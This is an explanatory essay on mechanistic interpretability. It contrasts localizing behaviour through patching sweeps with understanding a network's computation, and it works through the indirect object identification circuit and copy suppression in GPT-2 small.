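# Localizing a behaviour in a neural network versus understanding the computation that produces it

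## What a patching sweep finds and what it leaves unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the network's internal parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. With a language model, though, nobody wrote the source code. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and researchers then have to work out what procedure those numbers implement.

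Researchers often begin studying a behaviour by interfering with one component of the network at a time and recording how much the output changes. A component is any part that one can intervene on separately, such as an attention head or a single neuron. The result of this search is a localization, a finding that particular components have a causal effect on a measured behaviour. Papers usually also give these components functional labels, which are names that describe a job, such as "induction head" or "name mover head", but a component can matter a great deal to a behaviour without doing the job that its label describes.

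### Inside a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it back to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one without directly changing the others, although later layers will compute theirs from the altered stream.

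Attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. The usual formula stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals a sum with one term per head, so it makes sense to analyse each head separately. They also split each head into two circuits. The QK circuit, the product of the head's query and key weights, scores every available position against the current one and so determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, the product of its output and value weights, determines what the head writes into the current position's stream when it attends to a given token. For example, a head that copies has an OV circuit that raises the logit of whichever token the QK circuit alone has led it to attend to.

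MLP layers work on one position at a time. They pass the stream through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and write the result back. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of most of their analysis and said they had had much less success with them.

### Ablation, patching and paths

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see how the network's behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and a third variant replaces it with its value on another, randomly chosen input. As Kadem and Zheng recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), researchers had been reading attention patterns as explanations. They turned to ablation after experiments showed that very different patterns could yield the same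 prediction and that removing a heavily attended token often changed little. When Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time in 2019, they found that most contributed very little.

Ablation is not very selective. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations (the values its components compute on that input) reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that ablating a component hurts the model if any one of these matters. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with one from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model processes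 "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" separately. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one activation overwritten by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", changing that activation was enough to shift the model's answer.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the size of the effect as a difference between two measurements. In slightly simpler notation:

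effect of C = m(x) − m(x, with C set to C(x′))

Here x is the prompt being run, x′ is the other prompt, C(x′) is the activation of component C on x′, and m is a measure of the output, usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. If the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is 5 in the normal run and −3 in the patched run, the effect is 8. A patching sweep measures this effect for every component of a given kind and ranks them.

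The components a sweep picks out depend on x′. If x′ is "The Louvre is in", the sweep picks out components that deal with the landmark. If x′ is an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the sweep picks out components that deal with the language and may miss the ones that recall the city, since those may do the same thing in both runs.

The direction of the patch matters too. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, a clean activation is patched into a run on a corrupted prompt to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, a corrupted activation is patched into a clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary. If the output needs both A and B, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no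 effect. The statement in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output places the relevant information elsewhere is therefore too strong, because denoising A can have no effect even when the behaviour depends on information A carries.

A large patching effect can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer because its clean activation already contains the result of the head's copying. Someone who looked only at the score might credit the neuron with the whole computation.

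Path patching refines ordinary patching by following an effect along one connection. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researchers run the model on x, but take a sending head's activation from x′ and freeze every other attention head at its value on x. They save what the receiving component computes, insert that value in a final run on x, and measure the logit difference. The effect cannot have passed through the frozen heads. MLP layers are recomputed, so a route through an MLP layer counts as direct. The method can show, for example, whether A acts on the output through B, or acts on it directly while B only boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Path patching still yields only a map of which parts affect which. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a formalism for localization claims, which seems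 the right description.

### The larger of two numbers

Even when a patching sweep ranks components correctly, it does not show what each component's activation represents, how the component transforms its inputs, or why the components together give the right answer.

Suppose two models are meant to output the larger of two numbers, and testers use only pairs in which the first number is larger. In one model, component H copies the first number and the rest of the network outputs it. In the other, H compares the two numbers and passes on the larger. The testers save H's activation on (7, 3) and insert it in a run on (4, 2). Both models then output 7 instead of 4, so H gets a perfect patching score in both, even though it performs a different computation in each.

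Patching H between pairs in which the first number is larger cannot distinguish the copying model from the comparing model, however many pairs are tested, because the first number is always the larger number. Ablating H breaks both models, and a decoder trained to read the larger number from H's activation would succeed on both. Telling them apart requires a pair whose first number is smaller, such as (3, 7), for which the copying model outputs 3 and the comparing model outputs 7.

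Checking more inputs would not settle what H does, because a model can get (3, 7) right without a comparing H. Suppose a third model has the same copying H and a component K that overwrites the output with the second number whenever the second number is larger. This model is right on every pair, but its H is still only a copier. To find that out, the testers have to patch H from (3, 7) into (4, 2). K does not change the output in a run on (4, 2), so a copying H makes the output 3, while a comparing H makes it 7. The testers need a patch for which two specific hypotheses about H predict different results, and a sweep includes such a patch only by luck.

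### Four claims that papers run together

At least four different claims can hide behind a sentence like "H finds the larger number":

1. Effect: changing H's activation changes the output.
2. Information: one can read the larger number off H's activation.
3. Operation: H takes in both numbers and computes their maximum.
4. Algorithm: the network as a whole solves the task by comparing the two numbers and selecting the larger.

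The patch from (7, 3) into (4, 2) establishes the effect in all three models. The information claim also holds in all three for the tested pairs, even though H in the copying model has nothing to do with size. The operation claim is true only of the comparing model, and even there the algorithm claim could be false. The maximum of a and b equals (a + b + |a − b|)/2, so a network might compute it by adding the sum to the absolute difference and halving the result, without selecting either number.

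Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that published work often makes stronger claims than its evidence supports, and they set out what each kind of evidence permits researchers to claim. Their running example is refusal, when a chat model declines to answer a request. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say so for the conditions tested, but may not call the site *the* refusal mechanism or assume that the result extends to new kinds of attack. Similarly, ablating a circuit (a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour) shows the effect of that ablation on the evaluated prompts, but does not show that the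 circuit is the only possible localization.

One might think the remedy is simply to intervene instead of observe. The number example shows why this is not enough, since the patch of H was an intervention and three different models passed it. Joshi and colleagues accept the point and treat it as a separate requirement, identifiability: whether the evidence leaves only one explanation standing. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, and a magnet reveals it at once. (Whether any set of interventions can leave just one algorithm standing is a harder question, on which there are formal results.)

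Mueller and colleagues state that identifying influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding. They list localization as a separate goal from explaining a behaviour and from verifying a hypothesis about how the model produces it. Someone who wants to edit or steer a model may only need to know where to act.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction about the brain decades ago, after physiologists had found single cells that responded to very specific things, such as hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) asked what anyone would learn from finding the "grandmother cell", a cell that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. They would learn that it exists, but not why it is there or how the outputs of other cells combine to produce it, and they would be no nearer to programming a computer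 to do the same.

Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, and used a cash register as an example. The first level, computational theory, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its charge. The second, representation and algorithm, covers how it adds, for example by using decimal digits and working from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The third, hardware, covers what physically does the adding, whether gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since the same function can have many algorithms, each with many possible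 physical forms. Marr therefore urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from the behaviour of cells.

Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* had four levels, with an extra one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that an earlier version, written with Werner Reichardt, had the organism's behaviour at the top, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. "It outputs 7 on (7, 3)" describes behaviour, whereas a computational theory of the number task would start from what makes an answer correct: it must be one of the two numbers, and it must be no smaller than either. Copying the first number always meets the first condition but fails the second whenever the first number is the smaller. That explains why the copying model passed every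 test it was given and where it will fail, neither of which can be worked out from its patching score.

Several papers apply the levels to neural networks. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, list activation patching as a tool for the implementation level, alongside recording and stimulating neurons in brains. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) asks researchers to state the level of their main claim, and uses verb agreement as an example. The claim that a model writes grammatical sentences is computational. The claim that it locates the subject, identifies its number and then finds the matching verb form is algorithmic, and the claim that certain neurons encode the subject's number is about implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides the middle level into the study of representations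 and the study of algorithms, which is close to the distinction above between the information claim and the operation claim. Classifying patching as an implementation-level tool fits the sweep well, but it fits less well when a researcher designs the patches to test a stated algorithm, as in the case of H and (3, 7).

### What a sweep does achieve

Sweeps are still needed to narrow the search. GPT-2 small, the model in many of these studies, has 144 attention heads and therefore 10,296 pairs of heads. If a sweep cuts the candidates to ten heads, only 45 pairs remain, and a person can examine those by hand. Heimersheim and Nanda class one-at-a-time patching as exploratory, a way to generate hypotheses. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit at once, over a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour survives.

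A sweep also rules things out, within limits. If noising a head changes nothing, the model did not need that head's information about the difference between those two prompts. The head may still matter on other prompts, or for something the two prompts have in common. A backup head, which becomes active when the usual head fails, may also have compensated for the noising. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation made up about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is usually visible if the original effect was large, but a head with a modest effect could easily drop out of the ranking.

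A patching sweep generally cannot show whether the effect it assigns to head B would stay the same if an earlier head A were different. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain why in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose A feeds B through a linear connection, b = ma + c, where a and b are the outputs of A and B. Patching A lets B recompute, so b = ma + c still holds, while patching B leaves A at its normal value a₀. An extra term proportional to (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) in the rule that combines the two outputs would therefore be zero in every state that single patches reach, and would not change the sweep's results. If the rule can be any cubic polynomial, single patches through linear connections leave 30.0% of the dimensions of that class undetermined with two components and 71.4% with five.

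These results are about idealised connections, so the size of the hidden interaction in a real model has to be measured. Kadu and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 small, in the published circuit that supplies "Mary" as the next word when a sentence has introduced Mary and John and then continues "John gave a drink to". They changed an earlier head, forced the output of a later one, and checked whether the later head's effect on the logit difference stayed the same. In the median run it shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest single deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small shift in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the control effects were too close to numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues call the whole result exploratory.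 For these heads, assuming no interaction was nearly right, at least for how their outputs combine. Because the experiment forced the later head's output, it did not test whether the earlier head changes that output.

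## How heads get their names: the indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, describes the circuit that supplies "Mary". It is probably the best-known attempt to find the heads that matter and then name them by what they do. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads, then ran further tests of what most of them do. The tests are much stronger for some names than for others.

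### The task and the proposed algorithm

In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence introduces two people and one of them then gives something to the other. A typical prompt runs "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its right completion is the indirect object, Mary, rather than the subject, John, whose name has already appeared twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, varying whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) tested all 9 million sentences that fit one of the two word orders and found failures with particular names, including Lisa, that are not visible in the average. The right name had an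 average probability of only 49%, so the behaviour to explain is the model's preference between the two names, not why it expects a name at all.

A simple procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement this procedure, and sort them into seven classes. Three classes correspond to the main steps. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to", and make later heads attend less to John. Name mover heads, also at the final word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

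Their patches and ablations both use a second set of sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Kevin went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar but no right answer. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would be a poor replacement value because it would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit needs.

### Name movers

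Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. For each head, they patched only the direct path to the logits, using the head's activation from a three-name sentence. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

So far, this only shows that three heads write something at the final position that favours Mary over John, but not how they do it. They might copy Mary's name, make John's less likely, or pass on an answer that earlier heads computed.

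The next piece of evidence was that the heads gave the right name an average attention probability of 0.59. This suggested that they attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. Attention alone could not show that they copy, since a head can attend to "Mary" and write something unrelated to her name. Attention is also not a reliable sign that a head helps with the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ablated heads with a name mover's attention pattern in a model of about a billion parameters, and performance on IOI rose by 7 percentage points.

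Wang and colleagues compared each head's attention with its output. The output matrix assigns every name a direction in the residual stream, and the dot product of a head's output with that direction measures how much the head raises that name's logit. Across 500 samples, this quantity had a correlation above 0.81 with the attention the head paid to the name, for both John and Mary. However, an earlier signal could have set both the attention and the output, making them correlate without any copying.

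The third test removes attention from the picture. Take x, the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, and pass it through the head's OV circuit as if the head attended to that position and nowhere else. Then convert the result to logits:

logits = W_U · LN(W_OV · x)

W_OV is the head's OV matrix, and LN and W_U are the model's final normalisation step and output matrix. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the original name has one of the five highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

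This is good evidence that the heads perform an operation, in the sense of the number example: they write whichever name they attend to. It also limits what the label "name mover" can mean, because the copying doesn't depend on who gave the drink to whom. A name mover that attended to "John" would output "John", so whatever directs the attention must choose between the names. That fits with *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which found that part of the corresponding circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium is a general routine for copying from a list of options.

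The copy score also has a weakness. It uses the stream after the first layer, whereas a head in layer 9 reads the stream after eight more layers have added to it. Both tests were needed, because the correlation test used real runs and so covers some of that gap, while the copy score makes it unlikely that the correlation between attention and output is a coincidence.

A head's label can be well supported and still be coarse. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weight matrices of head 9.6 into singular directions, perpendicular channels that a standard matrix factorisation produces. One channel separates names from action words, with positive values for "Mary" and negative ones for "went". Another responds strongly to names, often more on the first mention than on later ones, and a third responds almost entirely to the first token of the text. These findings mostly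 describe what information the channels carry, and the paper leaves open what each channel contributes causally to the model's answer.

### S-inhibition heads

An earlier head can influence a name mover through its queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the heads seemed simply to copy them. They also set the keys aside, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to hold much task-specific information. They did not measure this, and their reasoning was only partly right. In one of the two sentences that *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traces from end to end, the name movers' keys carry a feature for a name that comes after "and", which helps the heads find the answer.

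Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The label "S-inhibition head" describes this result. Unlike "name mover", it refers to an effect on other heads and doesn't specify what the four heads write to produce that effect.

The four heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average probability of 0.51, so they presumably pass on something about John. It might be his name (avoid "John") or his place in the sentence (avoid the second of the two people introduced). In any one IOI sentence the two signals point to the same person, and an ordinary patch cannot separate them. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which they come apart. Starting from "Mary and John … John gave":

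- "Anna and Kevin … Kevin gave" keeps the position of the repeated name but makes the name irrelevant.
- "John and Mary … John gave" keeps the name but reverses the position.
- "Mary and John … Mary gave" reverses both.

Combining these changes gives six conditions. In each, they ran the model on the original sentence, replaced the outputs of the four heads with those from the altered sentence, and measured the logit difference between the original names.

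| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it used to prefer "Mary". The six results are approximately 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is 1 or −1 for an unchanged or reversed position, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for an unchanged, random or reversed name. The average error is 7% of the baseline. Both signals affect the model's preference, and position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The number example needed this kind of patch.

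Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, confirmed the position signal in another way. They factorised the heads' weight matrices and found that each S-inhibition head communicates with name mover 9.9 mostly through one or two directions. They then replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a point along one such direction. Moving the point one way shifted the name mover's attention away from the first name, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The replacement came from the weights, so it contained no information about the sentence. The strength of the evidence varies across the four heads. Deleting a head's strongest direction usually weakened the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, but it made little difference for 7.3.

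The meaning of "position" remained unclear. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of John, partly because the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56) when they patched the heads from sentences with a longer opening. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions that mattered here seemed instead to encode whether the repeated name had come before or after the word "and".

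Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without the autoencoder, by patching the outputs of the two attention layers that supply the signal. In one experiment, the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%. The test with the longer opening could not have revealed this dependence on "and", because a longer opening changes neither the distance between the mentions nor the side of "and" on which the name falls.

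### Duplicate token heads and induction heads

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the signal they send is about the position of the first. Some earlier head must have moved that information there. Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified four heads that mattered. From the second "John", two of them (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John", and the other two (5.5 and 6.9) attend to the word after it.

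Wang and colleagues called heads 0.1 and 3.0 "duplicate token heads". To test the label outside the IOI task, they gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and measured how much each head attended from a token to its earlier copy. Both heads ranked in the top three on this measure. Their attention pattern therefore does not depend on names or grammar, but the test did not measure what the heads write to the residual stream.

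Wang and colleagues had some evidence on that point from patching both pairs of heads together. Patching in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. So the heads pass on the position of the earlier mention and hardly anything about the name itself. The name signal presumably reaches the S-inhibition heads directly from the second "John", the word they attend to. The case would have been much stronger if Wang and colleagues had also checked the weights to see whether the QK circuit matches a token with copies of itself and whether the OV circuit copies information about position. They say they skipped both checks for lack of time.

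The name "induction head" comes from earlier work and refers to a head that, on text of the form A B … A, attends to B and raises the logit of B as the next token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this on repeated random tokens. Both are among the five heads that attend most to B and the twenty that contribute most to predicting it. In the IOI sentence, the same behaviour would mean predicting "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first, and this doesn't help find Mary. The circuit instead uses position information in the heads' output, which the name leaves out. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads produce this information.

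### Which label rests on what

The table covers all seven classes as Wang and colleagues left them.

| Label | Heads | Evidence | Untested or speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Direct effect on the logits; attention to the right name; output that tracks attention; copy score above 95% | Influence of the keys |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Direct effect against the right name; copy score of 98% with the OV circuit's sign reversed (average head: 12%) | Purpose; the guess was hedging against costly mistakes |
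| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Effect on the name movers' queries and attention; separate patches for name and position | Content of the position signal; why the heads attend to the second "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attention to earlier copies of random tokens (not 0.10); joint patch of position | How the heads detect a match and what their OV circuits copy |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Attention and copying on repeated random tokens (5.5 and 6.9); joint patch of position | How the heads produce a position signal |
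| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Effect on the induction heads' keys; highest attention to the preceding token in random text | What exactly the heads write |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Direct effect on the logits once the name movers are ablated | Why they exist; only four of the eight behave like name movers |

Some heads fit their classes only weakly. Wang and colleagues themselves call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy", and 5.8 puts less than a tenth of its attention on the word an induction head should attend to. The backup heads are all those that had an effect above 2% after the ablation and did not already belong to another class, so the class reflects how they were selected more than what they do. Later work found that the negative name movers suppress copying in general, which is a more specific description than hedging.

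One can test how heads are grouped into classes without testing the names of the classes. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, reasoned that swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped QK and OV circuits between pairs of heads, for 18 heads in six of the published classes, and used the size of the change in predictions as the distance between the two heads. They then computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads lie closer to their own class than to others. The published classes scored 0.21 and random classes scored −0.28, so the published classes are clearly better than chance, but heads within a class are far from interchangeable.

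### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit as a whole. Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when every head outside the circuit C gets its average activation from the three-name sentences, and let M be the full model. C∖K means C with the set of heads K ablated as well. (Strictly, the units are heads at particular token positions.)

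- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K within C, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- Minimality: for each head v in C, there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that the circuit contains no idle heads.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference under this form of ablation. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler, naive circuit without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, and it did even better, with a gap of only 0.1.

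Completeness tests for failures that a faithfulness score misses. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that whole mechanism, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the full model can still produce the answer with the other mechanism. The naive circuit fails in this way because it lacks the backup heads that the full model uses when the name movers are removed.

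There are too many sets K to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets and each class of heads in turn. In these tests, the full circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. They then built K one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap. The gaps reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and were similarly large for the naive circuit. One of the sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mix heads from different classes, it is hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks.

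Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. Removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads were already ablated. The largest reported change for backup head 9.0 was from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

These criteria test which heads belong to the circuit, not whether the heads are named correctly, because F depends only on which heads remain active. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition head" throughout would leave every score unchanged. The classes helped to choose some of the sets K, but the calculation never uses what a class is supposed to do. For example, with 9.9 and 10.0 already ablated, removing name mover 9.6 *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This looks odd for a head that is supposed to supply the right name (other heads may have compensated),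 but 9.6 still passes because the minimality criterion uses the absolute value of the change. The criteria also do not test the arrows in the circuit diagram, because the remaining heads keep all their connections to one another.

### A prediction, and the missing parts

One experiment bears on the algorithm. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", after the text introduces the two people and before it describes John giving something. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

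The model did get worse where predicted, but the three steps do not explain why it still did so well. Those steps would discard both names, leaving none to choose, yet the model chose correctly in more than three quarters of these sentences. Its S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the sentences used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand what happens here, and that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

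The largest omission is the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running in every test of the circuit, including the one that gave 87%. In separate trials they ablated these layers one at a time, and only the first seemed to matter much. But ablating all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. The later MLP layers evidently do something the task needs that the 26-head account leaves out. Wang and colleagues also could not explain the S-inhibition heads' attention or the effect of the normalisation steps. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces the circuit in finer detail, through small pieces of the heads' weight matrices, but gaps remain. For example, it is still unclear why only a few of the many pieces that respond to a token after a name matter for the task.

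## Reading a head's function from its weights: copy suppression

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the two "negative name movers" from *Interpretability in the Wild*. It lowers the right name's logit in the IOI task, which Wang and colleagues guessed was a form of hedging. On repeated random tokens the same head looks like an induction head in reverse, lowering the logit of the token that came next the first time. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argued that both behaviours are cases of one function with three steps:

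1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the text, so the head lowers that token's logit even though the prediction is right.

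McDougall and colleagues first checked this on ordinary web text. They sampled from the 5% of completions that head 10.7 affected most, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a token from the context was among the ten that the model ranked most likely before the head acted, among the two that the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. These are the head's clearest cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour.

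### The two circuits

The next evidence came from the head's weights. The copy score had tested OV circuits on names, and McDougall and colleagues extended the idea to the whole vocabulary:

OV table = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_E holds the token vectors, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer and W_U is the output matrix. The resulting matrix has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens. The column for "love" lists what the head would add to each logit if it attended only to "love", and the diagonal entry is the effect on "love" itself. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. Many of the exceptions were words like "of" and "their", whose earlier appearance in a text is little reason to predict them again.

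The result was similar on real text. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. Often the most suppressed token was a close relative of the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head therefore seems to suppress small groups of closely related words.

A second table covers the QK circuit:

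QK table = W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

In this matrix, each row stands for a token the model is predicting and each column for a token in the context. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the highest score in a token's row was in that token's own column. So if the model were predicting "love", the head would attend to "love" in the context more strongly than to any other token.

A head that only looks for earlier copies of the current word might also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens. So McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with "love" as the current word instead of the predicted word. The match became much weaker for head 10.7, whereas duplicate token heads match better in this version.

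### From weights to untested inputs

Patching a head shows what it does on the prompts tested. The weights are the same on every prompt, and the OV circuit is linear: if the head attends to a position whose vector is x, it adds W_OV · x, scaled by the amount of attention, whatever the rest of the text may be. The OV table therefore covers tokens that appear in no test prompt. (Researchers have decoded a few small networks entirely from their weights.)

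The argument has the same weakness as the copy score, because x in a real run is not the idealized vector in the table. McDougall and colleagues measured how this affects attention to the tokens that the head attended to most, in the completions where the head was most useful. Average attention to these tokens was 0.21, and it fell by a median of 0.09 when they kept only the part of the key input along the idealized vector. Attention also often fell sharply when they kept only the part of the query input along the predicted token's output direction. Something else in the stream helps to direct the head's attention, and they do not know what it represents.

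Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, causes a related problem. The calculation gives every input the same length, but in a real run the prediction of "love" shares the stream with much other information, and the more of that information there is, the smaller the prediction becomes after rescaling. The head's attention to "love" also depends on which other tokens compete for it. The tables can therefore rank tokens but not show how strongly the head will respond, and McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain precisely when the head acts or how much.

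### How much of the head this explains

To put a number on the account, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. They replaced these vectors with averages, except for those from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point. From each remaining vector, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They then calculated:

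effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the ablated model's predictions and the model's normal ones. D_CSPA is the value under this copy suppression-preserving ablation, and D_MA is the value when the head's whole direct effect on the output is mean-ablated. If D_MA were 0.100 and D_CSPA were 0.023, the effect explained would be 77%. The actual figure was 76.9%. Filtering the tokens alone preserved 95.2% of the effect, and trimming the vectors alone preserved 81.1%.

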